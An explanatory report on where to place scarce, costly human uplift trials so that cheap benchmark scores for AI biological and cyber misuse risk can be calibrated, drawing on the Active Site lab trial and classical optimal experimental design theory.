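# Where to place scarce high-fidelity studies of dangerous AI capabilities

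## What is an anchor study, and why are there so few?

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before they release them. The two main worries are that a model could help a person with little training make a biological weapon, or help someone break into important computer systems. Most of the tests are automated benchmarks, in which a program gives the model a fixed set of questions or puzzles and counts the correct answers. The result is a *proxy score*, which stands in for a direct measurement of the dangerous capability and is cheap to obtain and repeat.

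Developers and governments want to know how much harm people could do with a model's help, and finding out takes human participants, months of work and sometimes a laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways of testing for misuse: automated assessments, red-teaming by experts (who try to draw dangerous help out of a model), and human uplift trials. *Uplift* is how much access to an AI model changes people's performance, compared with people who lack it. In an uplift trial, researchers divide volunteers into groups, or *arms*, give one arm the model and another only the internet, and compare how they do.

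An *anchor study* is an expensive, realistic study of one or more models that evaluators use to learn what a score from a cheap test, the *proxy score*, implies about harm. Uplift trials are the main kind, though demanding red-team exercises and tests on real targets can serve too. An anchor study measures the *harm outcome*, for instance the share of participants who complete a dangerous-type task with a model's help. The *link curve* plots the harm outcome against the proxy score. The *harm threshold* is the level of the harm outcome above which a developer must add stronger safeguards or hold the model back, and the *decision score* is the proxy score at which the link curve reaches that threshold. A *design* is a choice of which score levels and conditions to study and how much effort to put into each.

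### From a low score to a claim of safety

A developer that wants to release a model has to give some reason for thinking it safe. So far the usual reason has been an *inability argument*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. This argument is normally part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice of making safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

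*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the inability argument for cyberattacks. Its top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is broken down into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person with no technical background who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test that on a working power station, so the developer picks proxy tasks, in this case puzzles in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer sets a performance threshold, runs the model, and checks that the evaluators got its best work out of it. If the score stays below the threshold, the developer concludes that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity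 apprentice".

The argument depends mostly on the step from the puzzles back to the real attack. Goemans and colleagues divide this step into two claims. The first is that the tasks are strong indicators of help in a realistic setting, and the second is that the threshold separates scores that make a practical difference to an attacker from those that don't. In the vocabulary above, the developer must show that the link curve climbs and also where it crosses the harm threshold, and could be right about the first but wrong about the second. Goemans and colleagues say the ideal way to set the threshold is by experiment, calibrating scores against the observed performance of real people, though expert judgement can also support the choice. They concede that volunteers in a study may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers, and that evaluators may face commercial pressure to choose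 tasks the model does badly on. They also say that a shortage of reliable uplift data makes an inability case less credible.

This gap did little harm while models were weak, because a model that fails basic biology questions will not coach anyone through a difficult experiment, whatever the shape of the link curve. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biosecurity tests, defends benchmarks partly on this ground. It argues that a low score is evidence against a real-world risk if evaluators have properly tried to draw out the model's abilities, although wrongly clearing a model does far more harm than a false alarm. SecureBio also grants that the connection between benchmark results and potential for harm is poorly understood.

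In biology, recent models no longer score low. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions about laboratory work, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The developer of such a model cannot use a low score to argue that it is safe. It can still argue that the high score does not translate into much harm, but that argument depends entirely on the link curve.

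### An invented example

To compare designs, suppose that proxy scores run from 0 to 100 and the decision score is 70. Evaluators can afford four anchor studies. Each measures the harm outcome with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the precision of a 100-person arm in which half succeed. The harm outcome rises by 0.5 percentage points for each point of proxy score.

Even in this simplified example, one study leaves a lot of uncertainty. For a model that scores exactly 70, a standard error of 5 makes the harm outcome uncertain by about 10 points in either direction at the 95% level, which corresponds to 20 points of proxy score. So even if the evaluators already knew the slope, a single result would be compatible with a link curve that reaches the harm threshold anywhere between a score of about 50 and about 90.

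### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, help beginners with the practical work of making a virus. Most earlier public studies had asked people to write plans or look up information, and the few done in a laboratory were very small or short.

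The team recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use language models, and the team then randomly assigned 77 people to the language-model arm and 76 to the internet arm. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Both arms had search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. The language-model arm could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without the safety classifiers that catch dangerous requests.

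Participants attempted five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The main outcome, which the team registered before the trial began, was success at all three tasks in the "core sequence" (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm had produced them.

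Only four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are about as consistent with a tool that cuts a novice's chances to a quarter as with one that multiplies them by two and a half.

The rest of the data seem somewhat more favorable to the models. The language-model arm had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The widest gap was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%, and it fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-culture gap was 79.7% against 62.5%, which was significant. People with language models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the language-model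 arm had a larger share of people reaching the step in 21 of the 22.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that pools information across all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that the effect is positive. This estimate is the source of the common summary that the models helped by "about 1.4 times". It deserves some caution because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, the interval includes no effect and even some hindrance, and the estimate concerns a single typical task. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

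The trial was much less sensitive than planned. The team had assumed success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and chose a sample size that would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Subject experts and practised forecasters, surveyed separately, had expected 12% and 27%. At the internet arm's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% for a tripling. Statisticians call this a *floor effect*. When nearly everyone fails in every arm, comparing the arms gives little information.

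As an anchor, the trial gives one rough point on the link curve. It shows that models with very high proxy scores in mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent virus-makers within eight weeks, and it makes a very large average effect unlikely. It is much less informative about a moderate one. If the true ratio for the core sequence were 2.62, the top of the interval, about 17 in 100 novices would finish with help, compared with 6.6 in 100 without it, and a government might reasonably care about that difference. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

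The mark is also hard to place because the trial's outcome reflects a changing mixture of high-scoring models. The team chose the three companies for their models' strong results on biology benchmarks, but participants could switch between models freely, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. The main results therefore don't show how a model scoring ten points lower would have done.

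It is still unclear why the models helped so little. Participants may have lacked the knowledge to ask good questions or spot bad answers, and both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Joe Torres, a senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) supports his account with evidence from the participants' transcripts.

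### What the trial cost

Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, puts its cost at $1.9 million. Four people worked for more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval, recruit the participants and run the sessions. By his count, four new frontier models (the most capable of their day) came out while the trial was running. Companies typically release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, which leaves too little time for a trial of this kind.

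Righetti does not think money is the main obstacle. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench, another leading biology benchmark, about $2.9 million, which is more than the trial. SecureBio puts a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and an adequately sized uplift trial at millions. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if reuse is counted, because a finished benchmark can be run on every new model for a fraction of its original price, while a finished trial covers only the models its participants used. Righetti counters that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so the yearly costs are closer than they look.

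He says the scarce resource is people who can run such trials well, especially on the operational side. He also says that most of the cost is fixed, and that once the participants are in place it is straightforward to add another model for them to use. That is true if participants in an existing arm simply get one more model to choose from. It is less true if the new model needs its own arm, which evaluators need in order to place that model separately on the link curve. At the sample size Hong and colleagues planned for, a new arm means about 75 more people. SecureBio guesses that researchers might repeat trials once a year, and Righetti has proposed one every six months, but on either schedule most models will never have a trial of their own.

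### Two ways to stretch a few trials

SecureBio proposes to address the shortage by looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict how much a model helps people. The phrase adapts "correlates of protection" from vaccine research, which are immune measurements, easily taken from a blood sample, that predict whether a vaccine will protect people. Researchers running an uplift trial would keep detailed records of how participants used the models, then match the failures and successes to benchmark questions about the same skills. If one model helped people avoid a common laboratory mistake and another did not, for example, the researchers would check whether a benchmark on that technique also separates the two models. They would also check whether differences in uplift between models are in line with differences in their benchmark results. Where the results match, evaluators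 could use the benchmark as a cheap way to estimate uplift for every later model, including before release. SecureBio thinks that a small number of well-designed trials could anchor a much larger programme of cheap tests in this way.

The proposal is attractive, but the Active Site trial does not provide the data it requires. To compare differences in uplift with differences in score, researchers need separate uplift results for at least two models. A trial that pools its models can support the first half of the method, matching particular mistakes to particular questions, but not this comparison.

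Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make a similar idea explicit as a regression. They define uplift as a ratio, U, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. They then propose to predict it from benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is how much predicted uplift changes when that score rises by one point. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials. For a new minor version of a model, evaluators would run the benchmarks, forecast uplift from the scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast passes a preset threshold. The predictors would differ by danger. For biology, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining a measure of how reliably a model follows instructions with graduate-level biology exams. For cyberattacks,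 they suggest combining a measure of general coding skill with tests of writing exploits.

The equation is a link curve with several proxy scores instead of the shared example's one, and each added coefficient requires more data from studies that are already scarce. With the example's four studies, evaluators could fit an intercept and three benchmarks, but the fit would be perfect whatever the truth was, so it could not reveal an error. The ratio U is also infinite if nobody in the control arm succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a flag for a novel capability, which is sensible for an alarm, but a regression cannot use an infinite value. When success rates are near zero, the ratio can be finite but unstable. In the Active Site trial, one more success among the internet users would have moved it from 0.79 to about 0.66.

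Past studies also measured different things. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public uplift evaluations has nine entries, four of which report no figure for uplift. Among the other five, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has an uplift ratio of 2.5 for drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon but 1.82 for reconstructing a virus on paper. Differences in results that come from how and where each study was run are called *between-study variation*, and recruiting more participants does not reduce them. A regression across such studies would mix the effect of a better model with the effect of a different trial.

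The paper's appendix addresses the related question of whether uplift on a safe stand-in task predicts uplift on the dangerous task it represents. It proposes describing each task with 18 numbers, for features such as complexity, field of knowledge and scale of possible harm, and using them to compute how similar the stand-in is to the target. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other. A pair passes if the correlation is at least 0.25. That is a low bar, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation and the main text requires 25%.

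Its worked example pairs a plan for making a benign protein with a plan for acquiring dual-use materials, assigns them a similarity of 0.78, and calculates an 88% chance that the stand-in is valid. Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the parameters for illustration. With a similarity of zero, the same formula still gives a 68% chance of validity, so the example illustrates the calculation but is not evidence that a stand-in is valid for any real task.

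Neither proposal includes a rule for choosing which models to study. SecureBio wants a few good trials but does not specify where they should fall along the range of scores. Vaccaro and colleagues come closer, because an alarming forecast for a model would trigger a trial of it. But the forecast comes from a regression on earlier trials, and they do not say which models to use in those trials or how to choose the spot checks.

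Newer work has not filled the gap. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives a detailed trial plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, in which some participants write an attack plan with the model from the start and others use it to improve a plan they have already made. It assumes that the model to be tested has already been chosen. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) treat selection under a budget as a mathematical problem, but they select benchmarks rather than anchor studies. The latter reports that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than their number, which may also be true of anchors.

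The closest thing to advice on which models to choose comes from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which estimates the ability of new models by having an AI judge compare their answers with those of reference models of known ability. The quality of the calibration depends heavily on the choice of reference models, and predictions about frontier models need highly capable ones. But each reference model takes only a few computer runs, so anyone choosing four models for trials on the scale of Active Site's has to turn to the statistics of experimental design, where the simplest case is a straight-line link curve.

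## If harm rises in a straight line with the score, where should the anchors go?

Two numbers describe a straight link curve: its height at a chosen score and its slope, which is 0.5 in the invented example. Evaluators know neither in advance. Each anchor study estimates the line's height at one score, with a standard error, s, of 5 percentage points.

Statisticians worked out most of the theory for this kind of problem in the 1950s and 1960s. Elfving (1952), in *Optimum Allocation in Linear Regression Theory*, asked which of several repeatable observations an experimenter should use to estimate two unknown numbers, and in what proportions. The simplest version of the theory assumes that errors are independent and equally large, which variation between studies can violate, and that the line is straight, because a hidden curve would bias the predictions.

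### The error in a predicted harm outcome

To fit the line, evaluators would normally use least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the results as small as possible. The fitted line always passes through the average of the scores and the average of the results. Write x̄ for the average score, ȳ for the average result and b for the fitted slope. The predicted harm outcome at a score x₀ is then

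ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄)

One source of error is ȳ, the average of n independent results. Each result has a variance of s² (the square of its standard error), and averaging divides that by n, so the variance of ȳ is s²/n.

The other source is the slope, which least squares gives as

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Sxx is the sum of the squared distances between the studied scores and their average, so it measures how spread out the studies are. The slope b is a weighted sum of the results, where yᵢ has weight (xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx. The squares of these weights add up to 1/Sxx, so the variance of b is s²/Sxx.

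In the prediction, the distance x₀ − x̄ multiplies b, and so the square of that distance multiplies its variance. The errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated, because the distances from the average add up to zero. The two variances therefore simply add:

variance of the prediction at x₀ = s² [1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx]

The s² in front is the noise of a single study, which evaluators can reduce by making each study larger. The 1/n is the uncertainty about the overall height of the line, which is the same at every score. The last term is the uncertainty about the tilt. The fitted line pivots at the average score, so a small error in the tilt has no effect there and a larger effect further away. The top of the fraction is the squared distance from the average score to the score that evaluators care about, and the bottom measures how precisely the studies determine the tilt.

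### Four ways to spend four studies

With four studies and a decision score of 70, the formula gives the following results for four designs.

| Scores studied | Average score | Sxx | Standard error of predicted harm at 70 | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 0 | 2.5 | no estimate |
| 50, 50, 90, 90 | 70 | 1,600 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.4 | 0.11 |
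| 40, 45, 50, 55 | 47.5 | 125 | 10.4 | 0.45 |

If all four studies are at 70, the prediction is the average of their results, with a standard error of 5/√4 = 2.5. These studies can't determine the slope, because any line through that average at 70 fits them equally well.

Two studies at 50 and two at 90 predict the harm outcome at 70 as precisely as four studies at 70 would, because their average score is 70 and the tilt term is therefore zero. They also estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.125, so a true slope of 0.5 would be four standard errors from zero.

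*Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs* (Broniatowski and Celant, 2014) gives the textbook rule that the best design for predicting at a point inside the range open to study is to make every observation at that point. For a straight line this is correct, but any set of scores that averages 70 does equally well, even if it isn't symmetrical. Three studies at 60 and one at 100 also give a standard error of 2.5 at 70, which is useful if few models score above the decision score.

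The evenly spaced design at 20, 40, 60 and 80 has the largest Sxx in the table, but it predicts harm at 70 less well than the balanced designs because its average score is 50. The tilt term is 20²/2,000 = 0.2, nearly as large as the 0.25 from having four studies. Evaluators using this layout would need about seven studies to predict harm at 70 as precisely as a balanced design does with four.

A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the results, in which the study at xᵢ has the weight 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx. For a prediction at 70, the studies at 20, 40, 60 and 80 have weights of −0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55, so the study at 20 contributes almost nothing. If evaluators dropped it, the standard error at 70 would rise only from 3.35 to 3.39. If they moved it to 80 instead, the standard error would fall to 2.6.

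Studies at 40, 45, 50 and 55 do much worse. They are too close together to determine the line's slope well, and the line must be extended a long way to reach the decision score. Their weights for a prediction at 70 are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6, so an error of 5 points in the study at 55 adds 8 points of error to the prediction. To get the standard error down to 2.5, evaluators would have to run the whole set of four about 17 times.

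A design like this could easily come about by accident. If evaluators study whichever leading models are available in a given year, the models may well have similar scores, possibly all on the same side of 70. For predicting harm at the decision score, it matters most that the scores balance around 70, and a wide spread is the remedy when balance is impossible. For estimating the slope, only the spread of the scores matters.

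### From harm back to score

Regulators and developers need the decision score, the score at which harm reaches the threshold. If the fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and is 2.5 points too high at a score of 70, it reaches the harm threshold about 2.5/0.5 = 5 score points too early. The error in the decision score is therefore approximately the error in harm divided by the slope. The standard error of the decision score is 5 points with two studies at 50 and two at 90, 6.7 with studies at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and about 21 with studies at 40, 45, 50 and 55.

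A shallower slope makes the decision score harder to estimate precisely. If harm rose by only 0.25 points per score point, the same four studies at 50 and 90 would give the decision score a standard error of 10. Evaluators can't choose the slope, but they may be able to choose a cheap test on which the dangerous models' scores are further apart.

If all four studies are at a score of 70, evaluators can't estimate the slope from them. Suppose they measure a harm outcome 4 points above the threshold. They then know that 70 is too high for a decision score, but the right score would be 62 if the slope is 0.5 and 54 if it is 0.25. To find the right score, they need an estimate of the slope from another source.

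Dividing by the slope is approximate, because the fitted slope has its own error. A more careful 95% interval includes every score at which the harm threshold lies within 1.96 standard errors of the fitted line. If the fitted line happens to be exactly right, the interval for the decision score runs from about 59 to 81 with studies at 50 and 90, and from about 59 to 90 with studies at 20, 40, 60 and 80. The second interval is lopsided because those studies estimate the line less precisely at high scores.

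With anchors at 40, 45, 50 and 55, the interval has no upper end. The margin of error grows faster with distance than the line climbs, so no score is high enough to rule out as the point where harm reaches the threshold. There is also a 13% chance that the fitted slope comes out negative, which would imply that more capable models are less dangerous but would reflect the design more than the models.

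So far the harm threshold has been a chosen number, such as a 30% success rate. A regulator might instead define it by comparison, for example as the success rate of novices coached by a human expert. Evaluators would then have to measure the threshold too. Perng and Tong (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Observations in Inverse Linear Regression*, studied how to divide a fixed total of observations between fitting the line and measuring the level whose position on the line is unknown. They decide the split step by step as results arrive, and prove that it approaches the best possible split as the total grows. Four studies is far from a large total, but the precision lost by measuring the threshold is easy to calculate. With two studies on the coached novices and one each at scores of 50 and 90, the standard error of the decision score is 10 points, twice what it would be with a fixed threshold.

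### When no usable model reaches the decision score

Balancing the anchors around a score of 70 requires models that score 70 or higher. An estimate would be most useful before any such model exists, because a developer would like to know what a score of 70 implies before training a model that reaches it.

Suppose that the models available for study score between 20 and 60. A line through the results at 20 and 60 predicts the harm outcome at 70 by continuing for another 10 points, a quarter of the distance between the two scores. The prediction is therefore the result at 60 plus a quarter of the difference between the two results:

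predicted harm at 70 = 1.25 × (result at 60) − 0.25 × (result at 20)

If evaluators spend a share w of their four studies' worth of effort at 60 and the rest at 20, the variance of this prediction is

(s²/4) × [1.25²/w + 0.25²/(1 − w)]

An error in the result at 60 shifts the estimate at 70 five times as much as an equal error at 20, so most of the effort should go to 60. The variance is smallest when the effort at each score is proportional to the size of its multiplier, which puts 1.25/1.5, or 5/6, of the effort at 60 and 1/6 at 20. The bracket then equals 1.5², so the standard error is 1.5 times what four studies at 70 would give. That is 3.75 points of harm, or 7.5 points of score. Four studies of weaker models therefore give about as much precision as 1.8 studies of a model that scores 70.

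Hoel and Levine solved the general problem in 1964, and Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019), in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*, give a short proof of the rule for the shares. Call the multipliers l and the shares w. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, guarantees that

(Σ|l|)² ≤ (Σ l²/w) × (Σ w)

Because the shares add up to 1, the variance term Σ l²/w is at least the square of the summed multipliers, which is 1.5² here. It reaches that minimum when the shares are proportional to the multipliers.

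For a straight line, the best places to study are always the two ends of the available range, however far away the target is. Moving the weaker model closer to the stronger one makes the multipliers larger. If the stronger model scores 60, moving the weaker one from 20 to 40 changes the multipliers to 1.5 and −0.5 and raises the standard error at 70 from 1.5 to 2 times the direct figure. An old model that scores 20 is therefore worth keeping available for study. The study at 20 was nearly useless in the design at 20, 40, 60 and 80 because the study at 80 already fixed the upper end of the line.

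Bos and colleagues also prove an equivalence that explains the factor of 1.5. Rescaling the available scores so that 20 becomes −1 and 60 becomes 1 puts 70 at 1.5. Among all straight lines that stay between −1 and 1 inside that range, the highest value any can reach at 70 is 1.5, which is exactly the factor by which extrapolation inflates the standard error. The factor therefore measures how large a mistake can grow outside the range while staying small inside it, where the studies could detect it.

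The factor is the distance from the middle of the range to the target, divided by half the width of the range. It grows quickly when the available models are weak. If the best available model scored 40 rather than 60, the range from 20 to 40 would give a factor of 4 and a standard error of 10 points of harm. Four studies in that range would estimate the harm from a model at 70 less precisely than a single study of a model at 70 would.

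The ideal split puts 3⅓ of the four studies at 60, so evaluators have to round. Three studies at 60 and one at 20 give a standard error of 3.8 at a score of 70, close to the ideal 3.75. Two at each end give 4.5, and four evenly spaced from 20 to 60 give 5.6. Evaluators could instead split the participants in the ideal ratio. With 400 people in total, about 333 would work with the model that scores 60 and 67 with the model that scores 20.

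The three-to-one split also limits the worst error across a range of scores. Levine's *A Problem in Minimax Variance Polynomial Extrapolation* covers designs that keep the largest error small over a whole interval, including a part beyond the data. With three studies at 60 and one at 20, the standard error is 5 points at scores of 20 and 80, and smaller everywhere between. No other way of dividing the same effort among models scoring 20 to 60 does better at 80, so none has a smaller worst error from 20 to 80. An evaluator who is unsure whether the decision score is nearer 65 or 80 therefore loses very little by choosing this split.

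All of this assumes that the line stays straight past the last model anyone has studied. Broniatowski and Celant call knowing the form of the curve "an important and strong assumption", and it is much stronger here than when the studies surround the target. If evaluators allow for one bend by fitting a parabola instead of a line, the best design puts about 11%, 36% and 54% of the effort at scores of 20, 40 and 60. The factor at 70 then rises from 1.5 to 3.5, even if the true curve is straight. *A Simple Solution for Optimal Chebyshev Regression Extrapolation* (Hoel, 1966) gives a simpler way to find the best design for predictions outside the range, and it also covers a broader family of curves than polynomials.

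### Three purposes and their criteria

The best design for estimating harm at a score of 70 differs from the best design for estimating the slope, so evaluators have to decide what they want to learn before they can judge a design. Statisticians label the common goals with letters.

A *c-optimal* design minimises the variance of one chosen quantity, a weighted sum of the unknown numbers in the curve, where c is the list of weights. If the line is a + b × score, that quantity could be the harm outcome at 70, which is a + 70b, or the slope, which is b. The five-sixths split is the c-optimal design for predicting harm at 70 from models between 20 and 60. Elfving proved that for a single quantity of this kind the best allocation never needs more than two kinds of observation, which is why the recommended designs use just two scores. Kiefer and Wolfowitz, in *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems*,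 later developed ways to compute such designs when only one coefficient, such as the slope, is of interest.

A *D-optimal* design minimizes the joint uncertainty in all the unknown numbers. For a straight line, these are the height and slope, and the design minimizes the area of the ellipse that forms their joint region of uncertainty. It does this by maximizing the determinant (hence the D), a single number calculated from the matrix of information that the design supplies. With a fixed number of studies, this is the same as maximizing Sxx, so the best design puts half the studies at each end of the available range, as does the c-optimal design for the slope.

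A *G-optimal* design minimizes the largest standard error of prediction anywhere in the range. It would suit an agency that expects to use the same link curve for many decisions, such as setting different thresholds for different kinds of release. Studies at 50 and 90 give very precise predictions at 70, but their standard error at a score of 0 is 9.1. With studies at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the largest standard error is 6.1, at both ends of the scale.

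These last two aims sound different but lead to the same design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that if evaluators can divide their effort in any proportions, a design is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal. The proof averages the prediction variance, in units of s²/n, over the scores the design uses, weighted by effort. This average always equals the number of unknowns in the curve, which is 2 for a line. The largest variance can't be smaller than the average, so no design for a line can have a worst variance below 2s²/n, and any design that reaches 2s²/n is G-optimal.

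Evaluators can use this to check any proposed plan. In the invented example, the floor is a variance of 2 × 25/4 = 12.5, or a standard error of about 3.5. Two studies at 0 and two at 100 reach it at both ends of the scale. If a plan's standard error is larger than that at any score in the range, another design would be better for the curve as a whole. The D- and G-criteria agree exactly only when the studies divide evenly between the two ends. With three studies, the best design is two at one end and one at the other under the D-criterion, but one each at 0, 50 and 100 under the G-criterion. Kiefer and Wolfowitz show that such differences shrink as the number of observations grows, but they will still affect programmes that can run only a few anchor studies.

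The two-ends design also does well at the decision score. With two studies at 0 and two at 100, the standard error at 70 is 2.7, against the minimum of 2.5, and the standard error of the slope is 0.05, less than half the figure for studies at 50 and 90. So if the link curve were a straight line from 0 to 100, evaluators could nearly ignore the location of the decision score and study only the weakest and the strongest models. Few would risk this, because evaluators can't detect a bend in the line from only two scores, and a model that scores 0 probably won't help anyone succeed at a hard task, so its study would run into a floor effect.

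Spacing the studies evenly does not, by itself, add precision. In *Spacing of Information in Polynomial Regression*, de la Garza (1954) proved that for a polynomial of a given degree, any arrangement of observations can be replaced by an equally precise one that uses only one more distinct location than the degree. A line therefore needs only two locations. For example, studies at 20, 40, 60 and 80 can be replaced by two at about 28 and two at about 72. The average score and Sxx stay the same, so the error is the same at every point on the line. The middle scores only add a chance to notice that the relationship isn't straight.

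Costs can also change the proportions. Elfving and Chernoff (1953), in *Locally Optimal Designs for Estimating Parameters*, both extended their results to observations with different prices. In the extrapolation problem, the number of studies at each score should then be proportional to its multiplier divided by the square root of the price. If a study of the model at 60 cost four times as much as one of the model at 20, perhaps because the developer had to supervise access to an unreleased system, the best ratio of studies at 60 to studies at 20 would fall from 5:1 to 2.5:1.

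### When the decision score is only a guess

Chernoff's paper deals with another difficulty that evaluators can't avoid, which is that the best design often depends on the numbers the experiment is supposed to find. The experimenter can only choose a "locally optimal" design, meaning one that is best if a prior guess is right. For example, if the decision score is 70, the theory recommends anchor studies at scores that average 70, but evaluators who were sure of the decision score would have much less need for anchor studies.

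A wrong guess about the decision score raises the error much more in some designs than in others. If the line actually reaches the harm threshold at 60, the studies at 50 and 90 have a standard error of 2.8 there, only slightly worse than at 70. If it reaches the threshold at 50, their error rises to 3.5, while the studies at 20, 40, 60 and 80 have an error of 2.5. The two designs have equal error at a score of about 61.

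Evaluators can include this uncertainty in the formula. If their best guess for the decision score is m, and the guess has a standard deviation of t, the average variance of the prediction at the true decision score is

s² [1/n + ((m − x̄)² + t²)/Sxx]

Uncertainty about the decision score thus acts like extra distance from the studies' average score, and only spreading the studies out can offset it. Suppose the best guess for the decision score is 70, with a standard deviation of 10, which is modest given that nobody has yet measured a link curve for a real danger. The typical error is 2.8 with two studies at 50 and two at 90, and 3.5 with one each at 20, 40, 60 and 80. It rises to 5.6 with two studies at 65 and two at 75, even though all four are within 5 points of the best guess.

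## What if the relationship is curved or jumps?

Studies at 50 and 90 hold up well when evaluators have misjudged the decision score, but only if harm rises in a straight line between them. Suppose that it bends slightly upward instead, so that the true harm outcome exceeds the old line by 0.01(x − 70)², where x is the proxy score. At a score of 70 nothing changes. At 60 and 80 the true outcome is 1 point above the line, and at 50 and 90 it is 4 points above. (Below 45 this formula would have harm falling as scores rise, so it only describes the neighbourhood of the decision score.)

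With two studies at 50 and two at 90, the results now average 4 points above the old line. The fitted line is therefore also 4 points too high on average at 70, where the true outcome hasn't moved. Statisticians call this systematic error *bias*. It adds to the random error that the variance formula measures, giving a total error of √(bias² + variance), which here is √(16 + 6.25), or about 4.7 points. Studies at 60 and 80 have a bias of 1 point and a total error of about 2.7. Four studies at 70 have no bias, so their total error is still 2.5.

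Running more studies doesn't remove bias. With sixteen studies at 50 and 90 instead of four, the standard error at 70 would fall from 2.5 to 1.25, but the total error would fall only from 4.7 to 4.2.

An upward bend makes evaluators too cautious in this case. The fitted line reaches the harm threshold at a score of 62, so a developer would add unneeded safeguards to a model that scores 65. If the curve bends the other way, the studies understate harm at 70 by 4 points and put the decision score at 78. A model that scores 75 would then pass, although its true outcome is about 2 points above the threshold.

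The direction of the error also depends on where the studies are. Suppose the curve bends upward and the strongest models available score 50 and 60, with true outcomes 6 and 4 points below the threshold. A line through those outcomes reaches the threshold at a score of 80, where the true outcome is already 6 points above it. So an upward bend produces false alarms when the anchors surround the decision score and false reassurance when they all lie below it.

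### How much should evaluators worry about bias?

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, objected that most of the theory of experimental design considered only random error. Considering only random error leads experimenters to spread their observations as widely as they can, even though a simple curve fits worse over a wider range. Box and Draper proposed assuming that the fitted curve is always somewhat wrong. They recommended marking out a region of interest, usually smaller than the region where experiments are possible, and choosing the design with the smallest average squared error over it.

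Their simplest case is a straight line fitted to a relationship with one bend. Rescale the region of interest to run from −1 to 1, centre the studies at 0, and let c be the average of their squared distances from the centre. In units of s²/n, the average squared error is V + B, where

V = 1 + 1/(3c)

B = α² [(c − 1/3)² + 4/45]

V comes from random error and B from bias. The size of the bend is α, the gap it opens between the truth and the line at the edge of the region, divided by s/√n. V always falls as the studies move apart. B is smallest when c is 1/3, which puts the studies at a typical distance of 0.58 from the centre. The 4/45 term remains under any design because a straight line can't follow a bend.

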